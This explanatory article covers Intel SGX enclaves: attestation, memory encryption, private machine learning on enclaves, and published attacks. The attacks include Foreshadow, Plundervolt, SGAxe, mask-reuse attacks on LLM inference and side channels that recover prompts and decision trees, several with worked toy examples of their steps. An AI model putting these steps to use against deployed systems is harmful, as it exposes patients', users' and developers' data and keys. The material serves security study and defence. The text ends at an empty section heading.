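# Intel SGX enclaves: private machine learning, attacks and use in AI governance

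## What does an SGX enclave protect, and how does it prove what it runs?

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a set of processor instructions, first shipped in 2015, that lets a program create an enclave. An enclave is a region of memory that the processor shields from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. The program can also prove to a remote party which code the enclave holds. SGX is one of the earliest widely sold trusted execution environments (TEEs), the general name for this kind of hardware-isolated computing. Cloud companies sell access to such hardware as confidential computing, meaning that data stays protected even while a processor works on it.

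Suppose a hospital wants a cloud company to analyse its patient records, but does not trust the company's staff or anyone who might have broken into its servers. Ordinary encryption protects the records in transit and on disk, but the server has to decrypt them to compute anything. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would avoid this for some computations, but Costan and Devadas judged its overhead impractical in *Intel SGX Explained*. They illustrate SGX with a cloud service for medical images. The enclave holds only the code that decrypts an image, processes it and encrypts the result. The code that receives and stores uploads stays outside because it handles only encrypted data.

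### Building, entering and leaving an enclave

The untrusted operating system builds the enclave. It has the processor create an empty enclave of a fixed size, then copy in the hospital's program one 4 KB page at a time. For each page, the processor records which enclave owns it, its address, and whether the program may read, write or execute it. The processor also prevents two enclaves from owning the same page. Because the operating system supplies the pages, it can read everything in them, so the program can't include secrets such as keys and records, which have to be added later.

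While an enclave loads, the processor keeps a running SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any input changes. The hash covers each page's position and permissions, and its contents in 256-byte chunks. The final value is the enclave's measurement. The hash includes position because a malicious loader could otherwise swap two pages without changing the measurement, so that a call to the error routine would run the routine that discloses data. Adding a page and hashing its contents are separate instructions, so a loader can replace, undetected, any code that the enclave's author left unhashed.

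A final instruction launches the enclave and freezes the measurement. In the first version of SGX, this also permanently fixed the enclave's layout. *Adaptive and Efficient Dynamic Memory Management for Hardware Enclaves* (2025) describes how the second version lets the operating system add pages of zeros later. The original launch step also required a token from an enclave that Intel had signed. Costan and Devadas considered this perhaps the most troubling part of the design because it let Intel decide who could write enclaves.

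Once the enclave runs, outside software can enter it only at points that its author chose. If an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the enclave's registers in protected memory and overwrites them with dummy values before the operating system takes over. The processor does not wipe the registers on an ordinary exit, so the enclave's author must write code to clear any secrets from them. Kisand and Randmets (2025) point out in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* that when the enclave calls a function outside itself, the host can change that function's code without the client noticing.

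An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it shuts down. To keep data, it must seal it, which means encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from a secret in the chip and the enclave's identity, then giving the ciphertext to the operating system to store. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes two policies. A key tied to the measurement works only for that exact program, so a version that differs by even one byte cannot decrypt the data. A key tied to whoever signed the program also works for later versions from the same signer, but older versions cannot decrypt what newer ones sealed. Neither policy stops the cloud company from returning an old sealed file in place of the latest one. To prevent that, the enclave needs an additional mechanism, such as a counter that can only increase.

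### Remote attestation

So far the hospital has only the cloud company's word that any of this happened. Remote attestation is the procedure by which a machine proves to a distant party that a given measurement runs on genuine hardware. Anati and colleagues set it out roughly as follows:

1. The hospital sends a challenge with a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old recording.
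2. The enclave generates a new key pair. It hashes the public key together with its answer to the challenge, and asks the processor for a report containing that hash.
3. The processor adds the measurement, the signer's identity and the enclave's settings, plus an authentication code that only one chosen enclave on the same machine can check.
4. That chosen enclave is the quoting enclave, a special enclave devoted to remote attestation. It checks the code and replaces it with a signature made with the attestation key. The signed statement is called a quote.
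5. The hospital checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expected, and looks for its own challenge and the hash of the public key.

The hospital can now encrypt its records with that public key. The cloud company carried every message and could have dropped any of them, but it does not hold the private key.

A matching measurement only identifies the code, so someone still has to read the source and decide whether it treats patient records properly. The hospital must also check the settings in the quote, because the measurement does not cover them. For example, an enclave launched in debug mode has the same measurement as a normal one, but the operator can read most of the debug enclave's memory.

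*Intel SGX Remote Attestation*, a guide from the Estonian security company Cybernetica, describes the chain of keys that lets a verifier trust the report's signature. Intel's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate Intel authority, whose key signs a certificate for the processor's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). The PCK certifies the attestation key, which signs the report. The processor derives the PCK from a secret in the chip and the identity of the requesting enclave's signer, so an enclave signed by anyone but Intel gets a different, useless key. Intel keeps a copy of the chip's secret to issue the certificate. Servers with several processors generate a shared secret on site, which also goes to Intel's registration service.

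The hospital therefore has to trust Intel instead of the cloud company. Kisand and Randmets write that one has to assume the hardware has no back doors and that Intel is honest and uncompromised. The hospital also depends on the attestation key staying secret, since anyone who steals it can sign quotes for code that no enclave is running. Attackers did later extract such keys.

Intel has used two signature schemes. The original, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), is a group signature. A verifier checks it against the public key of a whole group of processors and cannot tell which member signed. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) gives privacy as the reason for the choice. That privacy made sense for a laptop owner proving something to a film studio, but EPID suited data centres badly. The verifier had to send each quote to a service run by Intel, and some data centres have no internet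 connection at run time. Some also want to know exactly which machine answered.

The newer scheme uses ECDSA, a standard elliptic-curve signature, with a certificate for each platform. The verifier, or a cache in the data centre, downloads Intel's certificates, revocation lists and patch information ahead of time so that the verifier can check quotes locally. Intel has since discontinued the EPID service, and its *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists ECDSA as the only supported attestation type.

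### Two kinds of memory encryption

The processor works on enclave data unencrypted inside the chip and encrypts it before sending it to the memory modules. The encryption method changed greatly between the first client chips and the server chips of 2021.

*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the memory encryption design for client processors. Every 64-byte line of protected memory has a counter that goes up with each write. The encryption uses both the counter and the line's address, so the same data never produces the same ciphertext twice. An authentication tag detects tampering. A tree of further counters, whose root stays inside the chip, protects the line counters, so an attacker can't restore an old line along with its old tag and counter. This guarantees freshness, meaning that memory returns the latest value written. If any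 check fails, the machine locks up and has to reboot with new keys.

Gueron treats freshness as critical to attestation. Without it, an attacker could load a forged enclave, record its memory, then load the genuine one and overwrite its memory with the recording. The forged code would run while the processor reported the genuine measurement.

Each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, but every access may then have to fetch another level. The protected region was 128 MB by default and, according to Intel, never more than 256 MB before the third generation of Xeon Scalable server processors. Those chips, from 2021, allow 512 GB per processor and 1 TB on a two-processor machine. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that Intel made this possible by dropping the tree, and openly acknowledges the downside.

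| Attack on enclave memory | Client chips | Server chips from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads, alters or replays it | Protected | Protected |
| Hardware reads it | Protected | Protected only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once |
| Hardware alters it | Protected | Not protected |
| Hardware replays old contents | Protected | Not protected |

Enclave memory is still protected against software attacks because Intel added other checks. A spare bit in the server's error-correcting memory marks each line that an enclave wrote. Ordinary software that reads such a line gets a fixed value, and if an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, SGX switches off. At boot, trusted firmware also checks that no two protected addresses map to the same memory location.

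The "once" in the table needs explaining. Server chips encrypt deterministically. *CipherGuard* (2025) gives the formula for a closely related scheme in AMD's processors:

c = E(m ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

Here m is the data, a is its physical address, T(a) is a value computed from that address, E is encryption under a fixed key, and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. The formula includes no value that changes with each write, so writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext.

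Suppose the hospital's enclave writes each patient's test result into the same slot in memory, and the results are negative, negative, positive, negative. Someone watching the memory sees ciphertexts A, A, B, A. Without breaking the encryption, the watcher learns that the third patient's result differs from the rest. A watcher who also knows that the first patient tested negative can work out the other three results. On a client chip, the same four writes would produce four unrelated ciphertexts.

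*CipherGuard* describes a worse case, in which a program swaps two values if a secret bit is 1 and leaves them in place if it is 0. Someone watching the ciphertext can learn the bit by seeing whether the ciphertext changes, without knowing either value. In cryptographic code, such bits can be part of a key.

On AMD's system, the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, could read the ciphertext directly. *Obelix* (2025) notes that SGX forbids such reads, so on Intel's servers an observer needs hardware on the memory bus, which researchers built in 2025. With it, an observer can tell whether two writes store the same value on the servers a hospital would rent today. *TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that the discontinued client version resisted this class of attack. Kisand and Randmets still write that an observer cannot tell whether two writes match, which is true of the design Gueron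 described but not of current servers.

### What Intel left out

Intel promised that no software outside the enclave, however privileged, could read or alter its contents. It did not promise that the enclave would run, since the operating system can decline to schedule it, and it could not promise anything about bugs in the enclave's own code. The exclusion with the longest-lasting consequences was side channels, which leak information through timing, memory access, power or another by-product of a computation. Intel left defence against these to enclave developers. Gueron states that hiding which addresses an enclave writes to was not an objective, even on the client chips with the full integrity tree.

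The most direct such leak comes through the page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory and which the operating system still manages. The operating system can mark any page as absent. When the enclave tries to access an absent page, the processor stops the enclave and notifies the operating system, which needs the page's number to restore the page. The processor blanks the lowest 12 bits of the address, so the address reveals which 4 KB page the enclave tried to access but not where in the page. By repeatedly marking pages as absent, the operating system can collect a long list of the pages the enclave visits.

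In the hospital's case, that list of page visits might be enough to reveal a diagnosis, even though no patient record leaves the enclave unencrypted. If the code for diabetic patients is on one page and the code for everyone else is on another, the order of visits shows who has diabetes. The processor checks each page's ownership and position, which stops the operating system from substituting one page for another but not from watching which pages the enclave uses. Costan and Devadas concluded from their analysis of SGX's limits that a security-conscious developer could not "in good conscience" rely on it for secure remote computation.

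### Patches and revocation

Intel can fix some flaws with new firmware or new microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. The hospital then needs to know whether a given server has the fix. Intel calls its procedure TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, the components whose failure would break the protection. The PCK depends on the machine's patch level. A verifier compares each quote with a signed reference that Intel publishes and gets a status such as UpToDate or OutOfDate.

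The timetable gives operators a long time to install fixes. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, new reference data is available on the day Intel discloses a flaw, but only to verifiers who request the "early" version. Others get it 12 months later. The round that Intel opened on 10 February 2026, which concerns only its newer technology, TDX, becomes the default on 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a verifier using the default can therefore still accept a machine as up to date when it lacks fixes published ten months earlier. Intel also leaves each customer to decide whether to accept a machine reported as OutOfDate.

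### From enclaves to whole virtual machines

Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's successor to SGX, protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, rather than part of a program. The hospital could move its existing software across with little rewriting because it wouldn't have to split the program into trusted and untrusted parts.

The hospital would also have far more code to audit with TDX. Kisand and Randmets note that a typical TDX machine contains the Linux kernel, many ordinary programs and much third-party code, and has no equivalent of the SGX file that lists every call into and out of the enclave. TDX supports remote attestation but not sealing, so the hospital would have to arrange encrypted storage some other way. Recent processors use the same memory encryption for both technologies, which leaves both open to hardware replay.

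A host can watch memory accesses under TDX, as it can under SGX. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack in which the host combined TDX's page management with a cache side channel to locate each access to within 64 bytes, much finer than a page. The attackers targeted a language model running in an unmodified TDX virtual machine. They reconstructed users' prompts with over 90% similarity from the model's lookups in its table of word pieces, while all of the machine's memory stayed encrypted.

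## How has machine learning been run on enclaves, and what does it leak?

Several hospitals may want to train one model on all their records without showing those records to each other or to the cloud company. In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*, Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues (2016) proposed doing this in an SGX enclave. After remote attestation, each hospital sends its encrypted records to the enclave, which trains the model.

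Ordinary training code would still reveal something about the patients through the memory pages it accesses. Ohrimenko and colleagues prevented this by rewriting five kinds of learning algorithm, including neural networks and decision trees, as oblivious algorithms, whose memory accesses do not depend on the secret data. For example, an oblivious program can hide which table entry it needs by reading every entry and keeping only that one.

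The slowdown depends on the algorithm. A standard neural network multiplies every input by every weight whatever the input is, so it needs few changes. A decision tree normally saves time by following a single path from top to bottom, and it loses that advantage when the program has to touch every branch. The slowdown was still orders of magnitude smaller than with cryptographic protocols for the same job.

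### Slalom: borrowing an untrusted GPU

Even without obliviousness, enclaves were much slower than graphics processors (GPUs). In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) ran MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, at 16 images a second in an enclave and 900 on a GPU. Cryptographic methods were far slower than enclaves. Gazelle, a system that computes on encrypted data, took 3.5 seconds per image on a network that the enclave ran at 450 images a second.

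A neural network alternates between linear steps, which multiply the input by a matrix of weights, and non-linear steps, which apply a simple function such as setting negative numbers to zero. The non-linear steps make up only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, a large image network of the time. Slalom keeps the non-linear steps in the enclave and sends the linear ones to the GPU. Because the GPU is outside the enclave, Slalom also has to prevent whoever controls it from reading the patient's scan or returning wrong answers.

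The enclave hides the input by adding a random mask to it. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Slalom first rounds all weights and inputs to whole numbers, which lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. For example, with the prime 101, the weights W = [[2, 3], [5, 7]] and the secret input x = (4, 6), the correct product xW is (38, 54).

1. Before x arrives, the enclave picks a random mask r = (50, 80) and computes rW = (96, 3).
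2. When x arrives, the enclave sends x + r = (54, 86) to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies this by W and returns (33, 57).
4. The enclave subtracts rW and gets (38, 54), since 33 − 96 = −63, which wraps around to 38.

This works because (x + r)W = xW + rW. The GPU's owner sees only (54, 86). For every possible x, exactly one mask would have produced that pair, and all masks are equally likely. The enclave must use a new mask each time.

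The enclave checks the answer with a random test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It picks a secret random vector s, here (9, 4), and computes Ws = (30, 73) ahead of time. It then multiplies the unmasked answer by s, which gives 38 × 9 + 54 × 4 = 558, and compares this with x times Ws, which gives 4 × 30 + 6 × 73 = 558. Both are 53 modulo 101. The same test on the masked values gives 20 on both sides. If the GPU had returned 34 instead of 33, the unmasked answer would have been (39, 54) and the first product would have been 62 modulo 101, which doesn't match 53.

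A wrong answer passes only if the error multiplied by s is zero. With one test modulo 101, the chance is 1 in 101. The vector s has to stay secret, because an attacker who knew it could add an error that it cancels, such as (4, −9) when s is (9, 4). For a network of n layers, with k tests per layer and each entry of s drawn from a set of size |S|, the chance that any wrong answer passes is at most about n/|S|^k. Tramèr and Boneh used a prime close to 2^24, two tests per layer and about a million possible values per entry. For a 50-layer network, the chance is then less than 1 in 22 billion.

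The saving grows with the size of the matrix. Multiplying a vector by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes a million multiplications, while the check takes 2,000. The enclave also needs to keep only Ws during inference, which is much smaller than W. For VGG16 this cut the memory needed from 550 MB to 36 MB, which fits in the 128 MB of protected memory on the chips of the time.

The table gives the gain in throughput over running the whole network in the enclave.

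| Network | Answers checked | Answers checked and input hidden |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet, with some non-linear steps removed | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |
| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times | 4.4 to 9.0 times |

Checked outsourcing made standard MobileNet only 3.6 times faster, because its designers had already minimized the arithmetic in each layer. The ResNet figures with hidden inputs come from a preliminary version that did not construct the unmasking values properly.

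All the hidden-input figures leave out the time spent preparing masks, which is substantial because the enclave has to do every layer's matrix products itself, on random numbers, to compute rW. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues point out in *Slalom at the Carnival* (2024) that preparing and using the masks therefore takes longer than running the network in the enclave. They also found that Slalom's public prototype computed the unmasking values outside the enclave, which a comment in its code describes as insecure. The speed-up is still useful to a service with quiet periods in which to prepare masks, but a busy service would run out of them.

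Slalom also doesn't hide the model from the GPU's owner, because the GPU needs the weights W to do the multiplication. This is acceptable if the cloud company owns the model and the hospital only wants to protect its scans, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to run a secret model on a customer's machine.

### Why reused masks fail

Later systems were designed to protect the developer's model. TransLinkGuard, for example, scrambles the order of the weights and keeps the permutation secret in the enclave. It also masks the data passing between the enclave and the GPU, so that the machine's owner can't work out the permutation by watching it.

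Fresh masks slow a language model down. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, timed this on LLaMA-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Computing a new mask's effect took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds for each token (roughly a word or part of a word) that the model produced. A shortcut is to store about ten masks with their effects and mix them in random proportions, which takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

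The weakness is that every mixture of ten vectors lies in the same ten-dimensional space. In the Slalom example, suppose the enclave stored only the mask (50, 80) and multiplied it by a new secret number each time. Since 8 × 50 = 5 × 80, eight times the first entry minus five times the second cancels the mask, whatever the secret number was. From the masked input (54, 86), the GPU's owner gets 8 × 54 − 5 × 86 = 2, the same result as 8 × 4 − 5 × 6 for the secret input (4, 6). The owner has learned an equation about the secret input without knowing the mask.

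In the LLaMA layer that Saini and colleagues attacked, each vector has 14,336 entries. Ten stored masks leave 14,326 independent combinations of those entries unprotected. The attacker must first learn which space the masks span, and can do so by sending all-zero inputs, because the enclave then outputs only a mask. Slightly more than ten such outputs are enough. The attacker can then cancel the masks and see where the permutation sends each entry.

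Recovering one layer's secret permutation took about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and about 100 minutes for a model with 405 billion parameters. The attackers' rebuilt copy scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave. Storing more masks, or mixing a random subset of them, only delayed the attack.

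Two other systems, Soter and TSQP, have the same weakness in how they check the GPU's work. They hide test inputs with known answers among the real inputs, but build the tests from a small fixed set of vectors. An attacker who has learned the space those vectors span can recognise the tests, return correct results for them and tamper with the other results.

Saini and colleagues assumed a flawless enclave with no side channels, so no patch from Intel would stop their attacks. However, they ran the attacks on simulations of the protocols, and they broke a version of TransLinkGuard that uses stored masks. They justify attacking that version by arguing that designers have little choice but to store masks at this scale, since computing fresh ones on demand was 37 to 55 times slower in their tests.

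This attack does not work on Slalom, which draws every entry of every mask afresh and never reuses a mask. Its masks are therefore not confined to a smaller space. Generating them this way requires the preparation time that Bruhns and colleagues criticised.

Their own remedy looks less safe. The GPU prepares a fixed public set of 453 vectors, and the enclave adds up a secret subset of them to make each mask. They argue that finding the subset is computationally hard, but the cancelling trick doesn't require finding it. Whenever a layer has more than 453 inputs, some combinations of entries cancel all 453 vectors. Saini and colleagues did not test this scheme, but by their reasoning it should leak.

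### Federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals each train a shared model on their own records and send only the resulting updates to a central server, which averages them. These updates can still reveal something about the records. Running the averaging step in an enclave keeps the server's operator from seeing any single participant's update.

*OLIVE* (2022) describes a system in which an enclave, after remote attestation, chooses which hospitals take part in each training round and averages their updates. Everything else stays outside the enclave to keep the trusted code small.

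A model may have millions of parameters, so to save bandwidth each hospital sends only its largest changes, as a list of positions and values. This creates a leak, because the enclave adds each value to the running total at its listed position. A 4 KB page holds 1,024 four-byte numbers, so someone who watches which pages the enclave accesses learns roughly which parameters each hospital changed most. A cache attack can narrow this to groups of 16 parameters.

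Those positions depend on the hospital's data. For example, if a model classifies scans by disease, a hospital with many cases of one disease tends to change the parameters that matter for recognising it. If the hospital had sent a full update, the enclave would have accessed every position in order and revealed nothing.

*OLIVE* therefore requires the averaging step to be oblivious. The simplest way is to go through the entire running total for every value received, changing only the right entry. With a million parameters and a thousand values per hospital, this takes a billion steps per hospital instead of a thousand, so a practical system needs a faster method, such as sorting the values in a fixed pattern.

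### Stealing models through side channels

In 2025, Spielman and colleagues recovered a neural network's weights from an SGX enclave through the memory accesses of its activation functions, which are the network's non-linear steps. Tramèr and Boneh had considered side channels a minor concern for neural networks because a standard network performs the same operations on every input, but the code for some activation functions accesses memory differently depending on the input.

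Decision trees are much more exposed. Each node compares one feature of the input with a threshold and sends the input left or right. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) stole trees by observing which branches inputs took. Their attacker controls the operating system and can submit queries like any customer, but receives only the final prediction, with no confidence score.

Suppose the first node tests whether a patient is over 60. The attacker submits invented patients of different ages and sees which branch each one takes. Each query halves the range of possible cutoff ages, so seven queries narrow it from 120 years to less than one. Someone who saw only the final prediction often couldn't tell which branch a patient took, because different branches can end in the same prediction.

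On Intel's recent Xeon 6 processors, Sander and colleagues read the program's path from a register that records the last 194 branches taken. The processor keeps this record to predict the next branch. On AMD's protected virtual machines, they combined page faults with interrupts that stop the program after each instruction. They found vulnerable code in three popular libraries, OpenCV, mlpack and emlearn.

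The attack can reconstruct the full decision tree, including the order of its nodes, its thresholds (to a precision the attacker chooses) and repeated uses of the same feature. Sander and colleagues report that it needs fewer queries than any earlier method. The attacker must know the plausible range of each feature, but this is rarely hard for features such as age or height. Thresholds can also reveal information about the training data, which for a medical model is information about patients.

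All of this was foreseeable, because Ohrimenko's group had published an oblivious decision tree ten years earlier. But a developer who puts an ordinary library in an enclave doesn't get that protection.

### What oblivious training costs now

In *TENNOR*, Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026) tackled the harder case of training networks that choose among hundreds of thousands of labels, such as Wikipedia categories. Updating every output neuron for every example would be very slow, so ordinary training code uses a hash table to pick the few neurons most relevant to each input. But this choice depends on the input, so the memory accesses leak information about it.

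TENNOR still uses only selected neurons for each input, but hides which ones. It pads each group of neurons with dummies to a fixed size, then matches neurons to inputs by sorting them with a sequence of comparisons that is the same for all data. It also replaces the usual 50 hash tables with one and searches several neighbouring groups in it. This kept accuracy close to that of the original method.

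Qu and colleagues ran TENNOR in a TDX virtual machine and compared it with the same kind of training using Path ORAM, a general-purpose method that hides memory accesses by making extra reads and reshuffling the data. TENNOR was 13 to 470 times faster. On the largest dataset, it cut the time from 208 hours to 26 minutes.

The 26 minutes covers only one batch of 32 examples, so training on the full dataset is still impractical. It has nearly 1.8 million examples, and Qu and colleagues estimate that one pass through it would take 24,364 hours, or almost three years. The smallest dataset, with about 14,000 examples, would take 30.5 hours per pass. Both figures assume 44 processor threads, while the Path ORAM version could use only one, which accounts for part of the speed-up. The speed-ups also don't measure how much slower TENNOR is than unprotected training.

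TENNOR hides the values of the input features but not which features are non-zero. Qu and colleagues calculate that hiding this as well would add at most 0.07% to the running time. TENNOR is not designed to defend against attacks based on timing or power use.

### Protected virtual machines and GPUs

Newer hardware can run language models without splitting the work between an enclave and an untrusted GPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes how the whole model can run in a protected virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent, with a GPU that has its own protected mode. Nvidia's H100 has such a mode. The model's weights, the user's prompt and the intermediate results can all stay in protected GPU memory, so the system needs neither masks nor Freivalds' test. However, the user must verify both the GPU and the virtual machine, which gives an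 attacker a second attestation to forge.

Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisation used confidential computing in production and 57% said it was testing the technology. These figures cover all uses of confidential computing, not just language models.

Protected GPUs remove the arithmetic bottleneck that Slalom was designed to work around, but encrypting data on its way between the processor and the GPU adds overhead. Forough and colleagues list two open problems: the overhead at the scale of large language models, and side channels in text generation. The TDXRay attack reconstructed users' prompts from a model's memory accesses, which shows that a protected virtual machine does not eliminate these side channels.

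## How did software attacks break enclaves, and why is Intel withdrawing SGX?

The leaks described so far came from how a program uses memory, so a developer can fix them by rewriting the program. From 2018, researchers found flaws in the processor itself, which exposed enclaves no matter how carefully developers had written the code.

### Foreshadow

To save time, a processor may run the next few instructions before a permission check finishes, then discard the results if the check fails. This is called transient execution, and the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data.

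Foreshadow, an attack that two research teams disclosed in August 2018, used those traces to read enclave data. The processor keeps unencrypted copies of recently used enclave data in its first-level cache. When outside software tries to read an enclave's address, the processor normally returns a dummy value. The attacker avoided this by marking the page containing that address as absent. The processor should then have just reported an error, but it first looked up the address in the first-level cache and passed what it found to the next instructions.

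Suppose the byte the processor found was 83. The attacker's next instruction loads entry 83 of a 256-entry table. The processor then discards the byte, but entry 83 stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each entry and learns the byte from the one that reads fastest.

An attacker who controlled the operating system could also swap an enclave's pages out of protected memory and back in, which left their contents in the cache. This worked even when the enclave wasn't running, so oblivious algorithms didn't prevent it. The attackers took the key that sealed the stored data of Intel's quoting enclave, and with it the attestation key.

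Intel's microcode fix for Foreshadow clears the first-level cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave. Two threads on the same core share that cache, so Intel also made attestation report whether a machine runs two threads per core. A verifier can refuse machines that do. Intel has long since revoked the attestation keys taken with Foreshadow, according to *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020).

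### Plundervolt

Plundervolt, from December 2019, is a fault injection attack, which causes errors in a computation rather than observing it as a side-channel attack does. Intel's processors let privileged software adjust their voltage, for example to save power. If the voltage is slightly too low, most instructions still work, but some, such as multiplications, occasionally give a wrong result. Memory encryption doesn't help, because the error happens inside the chip, where the data is unencrypted. The attacker needs control of the operating system but not physical access.

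A wrong result can reveal a key. In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key includes a number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds either prime can work out the private key. To save time, many programs do the signing calculation once for each prime and then combine the two results.

With the toy primes 5 and 11, N is 55, and the public exponent can be 3. The correct signature on the message 2 is then 18, because 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If the low voltage spoils only the half of the calculation for 11, the enclave might output 8 instead. Anyone can compute 8³ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 55. Because the half for 5 was correct, 17 differs from the message by a multiple of 5, in this case 15. The largest number that divides both 15 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. The same method works when the primes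 are hundreds of digits long.

Defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs* lists three results. The attackers recovered an RSA key from one implementation, and an AES key from encryption that used Intel's hardware instructions for AES, the standard cipher. They also created memory errors in enclaves that had no bugs. A program often calculates how much memory to reserve by multiplying the number of items by their size. If the result is too small, the program writes past the end of the reserved memory. The measurement remains correct because the code hasn't changed, so a hospital that had audited every line would still be exposed.

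The attackers did not break remote attestation, but Defuse.ca considers it plausible that a well-engineered version of the attack could, since attestation relies on similar cryptography. Intel's fix was a microcode and BIOS (startup firmware) update that locks the voltage at its default setting.

### SGAxe

Clearing the first-level cache did not end the leaks. In their slides, *CacheOut and SGAxe*, van Schaik and colleagues describe how researchers began in 2019 to attack small buffers that hold data in transit inside the processor. Intel responded by recommending that operating systems overwrite those buffers. The CacheOut attack defeated this by pushing the victim's data from the cache into a buffer that the operating system had already overwritten. Intel told the group that the data had travelled along an undocumented path.

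CacheOut let the attacker choose what to leak, whereas earlier attackers had to wait for something useful to pass through the buffers. In one demonstration, CacheOut collected data from another program for about 40 seconds and needed 10 more to recover that program's RSA key. It also leaked neural network weights from other programs and virtual machines. Despite this, the underlying flaw had an official severity score of only 6.5 out of 10, or "medium".

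SGAxe applied CacheOut to Intel's quoting enclave on a machine that had every available update and that Intel considered trustworthy. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the machine's attestation keys and signed their own quote, which Intel's attestation service confirmed as genuine. They then set up a Twitter bot that signed quotes for anyone who sent it a message, including people who didn't own an SGX machine.

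Stealing an attestation key does far more damage than reading one patient's record out of an enclave. An attacker with the key can write an ordinary program that puts the genuine enclave's measurement, the hospital's challenge and the attacker's own public key in a quote, then signs the quote. The quote will pass all the hospital's checks, so the hospital will encrypt all its records with the attacker's public key and send them to the attacker.

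The false program can also return any result the attacker chooses. The SGAxe researchers told The Hacker News (2020) that nobody can rely on the outputs of supposed enclaves once the keys have leaked. If the hospital accepts any genuine Intel processor, a key stolen from a second-hand PC works as well as one from the cloud company's servers. Intel still used EPID at the time, so the verifier might not be able to trace a false quote to a processor.

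Intel responded with another microcode update, followed by a TCB recovery that invalidated all earlier attestation keys. Van Schaik and colleagues knew of no criminal use of either attack, but neither attack leaves traces in ordinary logs, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there were none.

### What happened in deployed products

*How Stuff Gets eXposed* (2022), better known as SGX.Fail, examined how long fixes for SGX flaws took to reach users and what happened to two products in the meantime. For six major flaws, hardware makers took almost two months on average to release the BIOS updates that carry Intel's microcode. Some products had the fix before the flaw became public, while others got it months later or never.

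The first product was PowerDVD, a program from CyberLink that plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. It kept the decryption keys in an enclave so that the owner of the PC couldn't copy them. Four years after the Foreshadow attack became public, the researchers extracted the attestation keys from a laptop processor that didn't have the fix. They could then run CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX and watch every step. The service that hands out disc keys couldn't distinguish this from a real enclave, so it sent the keys. Anyone with those disc keys could play the discs without SGX.

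Intel's service reported such machines as out of date, but PowerDVD accepted them anyway. Otherwise, CyberLink would have had to tell customers to update their BIOS before watching a film.

The second product was the Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs on encrypted data. Every machine on the network held the same master key in its enclave. In August 2022, researchers published a flaw called ÆPIC Leak, in which the chip's interrupt controller returned leftover data, including data from enclaves. The SGX.Fail researchers bought a cheap PC with the flaw, joined the network by following its public instructions, and extracted the master key. The key could decrypt every private transaction made since the current chain began, but it could not forge entries or, in general, steal funds.

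| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers report the flaw to Intel privately |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail team confirms that it affects the Secret Network and tells the developers |
| 4 October 2022 | The network stops accepting new nodes |
| 2 November 2022 | It readmits processor types without the flaw |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's TCB recovery takes effect for some platforms |

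Intel had planned the recovery for 7 March 2023 but moved it to an earlier date after hearing from the SGX.Fail team. Even so, the recovery did not cover many popular servers and desktops until January 2023. Until then, Intel's service still classified unpatched machines as trustworthy.

Anyone who had joined with a vulnerable machine before the freeze could still extract the master key later, offline, because each node stores its own sealed copy. The network's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. The estimate excludes attackers who had prepared a machine without registering it on the blockchain.

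SGX.Fail argues that such delays force developers to choose between security and usability. They can require patched machines and lose customers, or accept machines that attackers know how to break. CyberLink faced this choice with PowerDVD, which runs on customers' own machines. Many customers will never update a BIOS, and some manufacturers never publish an update. CyberLink also had little reason to require patches, since the film studios bear most of the loss when disc keys leak.

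The argument fits the Secret Network less well. If the 4% estimate is roughly right, refusing vulnerable machines would have excluded few participants, and the network did refuse them within days of learning about the problem. Its main difficulty was that, before the TCB recovery, the developers could recognise a vulnerable type of processor but couldn't tell whether a particular one had the patch. The network's design made things worse because every enclave held the same master key, so breaking a single node was enough to expose it.

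A hospital that rents servers has an easier choice because the cloud company can patch all its machines at once. If the hospital asks for Intel's early reference data, it can refuse to use any machine that lacks the fix.

### Intel's answer, and a key that patches cannot replace

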